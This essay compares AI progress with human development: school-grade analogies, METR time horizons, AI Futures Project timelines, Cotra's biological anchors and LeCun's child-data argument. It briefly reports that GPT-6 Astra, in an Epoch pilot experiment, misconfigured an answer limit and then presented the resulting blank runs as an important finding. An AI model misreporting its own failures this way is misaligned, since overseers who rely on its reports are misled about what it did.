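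Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objected in August 2024 that the comparison with a bright high schooler was the argument's first "leap of faith". The objection is right about the 2027 date, but much of the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Anyone who accepted the first three steps should have taken seriously the possibility of an AI system that could work as a researcher by 2027, which is how Aschenbrenner put it in his more careful passages. Elsewhere he wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly any job that a person can do remotely. That stronger claim does depend on the school-grade comparison, or on better evidence in its place.

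### The PhD-level expert

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, offered "expert-level intelligence". At the launch, Sam Altman compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", PBS reported. He said that GPT-3 had felt like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

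Aschenbrenner had put both of those models lower. He called GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a high schooler, a gap of about nine years. Altman's two grades are about four years apart. OpenAI released the models less than three years apart, so AI moved through the grades about three times as fast as a child by Aschenbrenner's ranking and about one and a half times as fast by Altman's. Neither man can show that the other is wrong, because there is no test for a model's grade.

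A more capable model can get a lower label. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted (Latent Space reported both remarks). An intern normally ranks below an expert with a doctorate, which is how Altman had described GPT-5, yet GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-5. Pachocki was presumably describing how much of a researcher's work the model could do, whereas Altman was describing what it was like to talk to GPT-5.

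### What the best models can do in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Very few people with doctorates in mathematics could answer most of these questions, because they come from many specialities.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra therefore fell short on most of the projects, although it had answered nearly all the mathematics questions correctly.

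In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also gave six models tasks that Epoch AI employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they use for people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

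One of the tasks was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability. The result makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because the test leaves out tasks they have mastered. Epoch had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right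 at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

People's abilities are uneven too. A professor of mathematics would probably fail most freelance projects in animation or architecture, so part of the gap between FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index exists only because the index covers many trades. That explanation works less well for Epoch's pilot experiment, because someone who can do research mathematics would almost certainly look into why a fifth of her results were blank.

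An employer can assume that an applicant who finished high school can read a timetable, because pupils in the same grade have had similar lessons. Similar assumptions about models are unsafe, and even the ranking of two models depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index by subject and found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics, by enough to set a record, but three points behind in software engineering.

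Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That label is more accurate than any grade because it leads people to expect gaps, though they still have to find out where the gaps are.

### How the grades mislead

Continuing Aschenbrenner's arithmetic shows the problem with treating grades as even steps. On his scale, GPT-4 was about 17 in 2023. At three times a child's pace, AI would be about 29 in 2027, a plausible age for a young researcher, and about 41 in 2031. People change enormously between 4 and 17, but a researcher of 41 is often not much cleverer than she was at 29. If AI improved as much in the four years after 2027 as it did in the four before GPT-4, a comparison with human ages would hardly show it.

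School grades also end at the doctorate, so a listener may assume that AI will slow down or stop there. Aschenbrenner said he expected superintelligence soon after AGI, but his scale has no grade for it. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first learned the board game Go by imitating experts and then played millions of games against itself. It became better than any human player because learning through self-play doesn't stop working at the level of the best human. Mathematics is beginning to look similar. According to OpenAI's page on *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-open problems, something no doctoral examination would ask of a candidate.

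A grade also describes one person, whereas Aschenbrenner thought millions of automated researchers might compress ten years of progress in training methods into one year or less. No doctoral student could do that, so a reader who pictures the 2027 system as one very good graduate will underestimate what it could change.

People who call AI a child make the opposite mistake about time. In October 2025, two months after Altman's remark about a PhD-level expert, Andrej Karpathy said that language models felt to him like kindergarten or elementary school pupils. A six-year-old is about twenty years away from a doctorate. That same month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, and the best agent they tested successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. About thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. Karpathy fairly described the models as uneven, but anyone who used the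 child's age to estimate how long they had to prepare would have badly overestimated the time.

The ladder did better than that, and it was easier to understand than a graph of effective compute. Most people can see that a preschooler who reaches the end of high school in four years is growing up alarmingly fast. Experts needed the warning too. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on them before 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later. Aschenbrenner also correctly expected chatbots to become agents that reason at length and use computers, but he based this on what was holding the models back, not on the school grades.

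### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that also compares them with people but doesn't give them an age. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish much faster. In its simplest form, the method assumes that:

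log-odds of success = b × log(time horizon ÷ time a person needs)

Here b determines how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 25 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Those two figures make b about 0.8. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 98% chance on a task that takes a person one minute and a 26% chance on one that takes a full working day. These estimates are far more useful than the label "PhD-level" to someone deciding which tasks to let the model do alone.

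Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three and a half months after GPT-5, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That is roughly double GPT-5's horizon, which fits the doubling time of about four months reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The scale also has no last grade, although very long tasks are hard to time because few people will spend months on a test.

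Like school grades, time horizons have uneven steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But he could find this unevenness and draw a curve that corrects for it because the scale is based on recorded times and results.

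The trend is also more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The largest doubt is whether results on software tasks apply to other work. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One new task was to design a test of AI models that METR could use. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

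### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has faced the same missing step as Aschenbrenner. Its members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date slightly more likely than not. They later built a forecasting model based on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

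They therefore turned to uplift, a measure of how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. They estimate how long the extra speed (uplift minus 1) takes to double, and project the trend forward. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. After one doubling they would work twice as fast, and after another, three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, because an AI that could do all of the engineers' work would produce a very large uplift.

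The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times in response to new evidence. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group considers AI researchers superhuman when a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

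On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They tried several ways of projecting from the new evidence:

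| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their forecasting model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in uplift per point on Epoch's index of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
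| Continuing the rise in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates are less independent than they look. Several depend on data from one company, including its employees' own impressions of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration at Anthropic anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Most of the methods also extend a recent trend in a straight line or at a constant growth rate, as Aschenbrenner did. Epoch's results are another reason for caution, because in the same month the models were still bad at picking out the important finding in an experiment, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

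The group still compares AI with people. Its forecasting model needs an estimate of how good an AI's research judgement is. In the typical run that matches the new evidence, that judgement had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. This comparison covers one ability and one profession, so a bad result on planning experiments would be direct evidence against it, whereas no result could show that GPT-4 was in tenth grade. The earliest date in the table is about three months after the forecast, so some of these methods will soon be proved wrong if progress at Anthropic doesn't speed up further.

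## Forecasts that use a human childhood as a measure

A school grade is a rough label that nobody can check. Some researchers have tried to be more exact by comparing the number of calculations a growing brain performs, or the amount of data it receives, with the totals for AI systems. Two well-known attempts point in opposite directions. Taken at face value, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 figure implied that human-level AI was close, while Yann LeCun's implied that language models had received far less data than a four-year-old.

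### A brain's lifetime of calculation

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the risks of AI. She wanted to estimate when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That depended on how much computation its training would take. Nobody knew, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked for guidance in biology. One of her six hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, starts from the number of calculations a human brain performs while a person grows up:

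10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

A billion seconds is about 32 years, her estimate of the time from birth to a person's most productive age. The brain's speed is much less certain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to reproduce one signal.

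Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ operations to be enough. Models already needed far more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also have a head start from evolution, such as a rough idea of what faces look like. And human inventions tend to cost much more to make than their natural counterparts, often by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. She "somewhat arbitrarily" raised her central estimate a thousandfold, to about 10²⁷.

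Even then she thought the hypothesis was probably wrong. AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ operations and cost roughly $1 million to train. If a few more factors of ten could produce something worth trillions of dollars, she argued, some company would already have paid for them. She gave the lifetime anchor the lowest weight of the six:

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
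| Lifetime | One brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network somewhat larger than a brain on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The larger-than-brain network, on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The larger-than-brain network, on tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
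| Evolution | All calculations by animal brains since the first nerve cells, about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

### Checking the anchor against real training runs

Developers have since trained models with far more than 10²⁴ operations. Dividing a model's training computation by the brain's estimated speed gives the time a brain would need to perform the same number of operations.

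| Model | Operations in training | Time a brain would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 10 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 250 to 1,300 years |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10²⁶ | Less than 3,200 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 years |

GPT-3's ten years happen to fit Aschenbrenner's description of it as an elementary schooler. GPT-4, his high schooler, would be at least 250.

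The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run. It is 500 times the lifetime anchor and half of Cotra's adjusted figure, but Cotra's figure assumed the training methods of 2020. If methods have become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's data suggest, a run of that size with 2025 methods would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That is more than a hundred times her central estimate for the lifetime anchor, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed. She had allowed for a long tail of higher values, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it supports her decision to give it little weight.

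The number of operations doesn't even rank AI models reliably. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had overestimated how much computation the company used, and that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest models may have used more. If a 2026 Claude model can outperform Grok 4 after a fifth of the computation, we shouldn't expect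 to predict when a model will match a person from the number of operations used to train it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay consists of invented conversations, the first set in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who had projected that AI would match people by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

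Defenders of Cotra's report replied that Yudkowsky had misread its purpose. They said she was using several biological numbers to mark out a plausible range, not claiming that AI would arrive when a training run reached one of them. She thought it about 90% likely that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit decades away is little help if researchers are likely to find a method that needs less computation long before then.

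The reply works better for evolution than for childhood. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a search at least as good should need no more computation than natural selection used. A child's 10²⁴ operations don't set a similar limit, because the child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed. A machine without that design may need far more computation, and one with a better design might need less.

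The method of Cotra's report has held up better than its date. The report gave even odds of transformative AI by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In a 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls that date implausibly late. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve steadily with computation, and he finds no sign so far of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to upset her calculations. Yudkowsky was right, however, that the date was too late.

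Alexander traces most of the error to the efficiency of training methods. Cotra expected it to rise by about 30% a year, partly because of a study of image recognition, but it rose by about 200%. Forecasters had expected efficiency and computation together to grow 3.6-fold each year, but they grew 10.7-fold, which over five years compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. A later version of the model with the corrected numbers gives a date of about 2030. Alexander also found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely have changed the forecast, so the comparison with a lifetime did little to help or harm it.

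### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses childhood to argue that text is too poor a source for a machine to learn how the world works. He favours systems that learn from video, such as V-JEPA, the network that passed a test of infants' knowledge of objects.

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, copied out an early version of LeCun's calculation. It runs roughly as follows:

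child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

language model: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models have read. By 2026, his estimates no longer showed a gap. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports them as about 10¹⁴ bytes each for the child's vision and all the text on the internet.

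| | Early version | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate for each nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | About 1 byte per second (implied) |
| What the child has seen by age four | 10¹⁵ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's lead | About 50-fold | None |

Most of the children's lead disappeared because LeCun cut the rate at which he assumed the optic nerve carries data to a tenth of his earlier figure. The rest disappeared because he counted more text.

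*On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates that a three-year-old would need to receive 474 kilobits of information per second of experience to have received as much as Llama, a language model Meta released that year. With LeCun's newer total for text and a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, the figure would be about 14 megabits per second. Estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, so a young child has received more information than a language model from 2023 but less than one trained on all of the internet's text.

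The argument would fail even with a better estimate of the nerve rate, because bytes don't measure what anyone learns. At one byte per fibre per second, a child's eyes send her brain about 7 gigabytes an hour, as much as the text of 14,000 novels, whether she spends the hour at the zoo or staring at the ceiling.

LeCun accepts that video is repetitive and regards this as an advantage. A system that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover, and one frame usually helps a great deal in predicting the next. That is a good reason to train on video, as the results with head-mounted cameras suggest. But if video is useful because it is repetitive, the total number of bytes doesn't measure how much useful information a child has received.

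Children who are blind from birth are a more direct test. Hearing and touch together have perhaps 300,000 nerve fibres, against 2 million for sight, so by LeCun's method a blind child receives about a seventh of the data a sighted child does. Blind children still learn to talk and reason. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who even made sensible use of words about seeing. When told to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, because for her "looking" meant exploring by touch.

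The example of blind children shows that a child's intelligence doesn't depend on the huge amount of data that comes through the eyes. It leaves open whether a mind needs some experience of the physical world, because blind children still move around and handle things. The record of AI models since LeCun first made the argument is also mixed. They still do badly on questions about photographs that people answer at a glance, as he would expect. But systems trained largely on text and code now do advanced mathematics, which people might have thought impossible with so little visual data.

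### How much a learner needs

A child receives far fewer words than a language model does in training. Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. The child is also far behind the model in calculations but about level in bytes, so a forecaster's answer depends heavily on the unit they choose.

Some people instead conclude from the gap in words that a system which needs so much more practice than a child must lack something essential. *AI Learning Efficiency*, written by the parent of a four-month-old, makes this argument and gives the gap as one reason to doubt that language models are on the way to general intelligence.

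Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, made a more careful version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, while models generalise much worse than people. An obvious objection is that the teenager has had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and inherits abilities that evolved over millions of years. Sutskever replied that people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He guessed that AI able to learn as well as people was 5 to 20 years away.

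The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, had raised a related problem in an essay that June. He argued that employees are valuable largely because they learn on the job, noticing their mistakes and picking up what a particular client likes. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, then sending the student away and writing better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play that way. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

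### Two conclusions from the same fact

Children show that much more efficient learning is possible. A child learns a language from fewer than 100 million words, and one example is enough to prove that no law of nature requires the trillions used to train language models. The example doesn't show how to build a system that learns this efficiently, or how much of a child's success depends on what she inherits.

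AI could become powerful without learning like a child, as driving shows. Waymo's robotaxis learned from far more real and simulated driving than any teenager gets. By 2025 they had covered tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and the company reported far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance.

Inefficient learning is less of a problem for a machine than for a person, because a company can train a model once and copy it, whereas every teenager has to learn to drive for herself. If a model needs 100,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, and a million copies then do that job, the practice per copy is a tenth of what one person needs.

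Mathematics in 2026 is a harder test, since a proof of an open problem can't be copied from the training data. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing on the third day of its run. An OpenAI system produced a proof on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Physicists have affirmed the computer-checked version, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026). In November 2026, a proof was found with AI for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Nothing suggests that these systems learned from as little data as a child does. Anyone who had waited for child-like learning as a sign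 that AI was becoming powerful would have missed all three advances.

Sutskever answers this by comparing models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a worse career than a friend who practised for 100 hours and has better judgement. Mathematics suits the first student because a computer can check proofs and so provide almost unlimited practice, much more than other work offers. Claude Fable 5.1 failed to pick up Epoch AI's house style for charts from many examples, whereas a new employee would probably have needed only a few.

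So inefficient learning probably does hold AI back in jobs where examples are scarce and no program can grade the work. Forecasters estimating when models will replace a company's office staff should take Patel's argument seriously, but it is much less relevant to work with plentiful practice and clear results. For example, a program can check whether an attack on a computer network succeeded, and Mythos 5 was already dangerously good at such attacks in July 2026.

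The gap between children and models also shows how much room there is for improvement. If researchers, or AI systems doing research, close even part of it, models could improve quickly without larger training runs. Patel himself expected sudden progress once AI could learn on the job, because copies of a model working in thousands of jobs could pool what they had learned in a way human employees can't.
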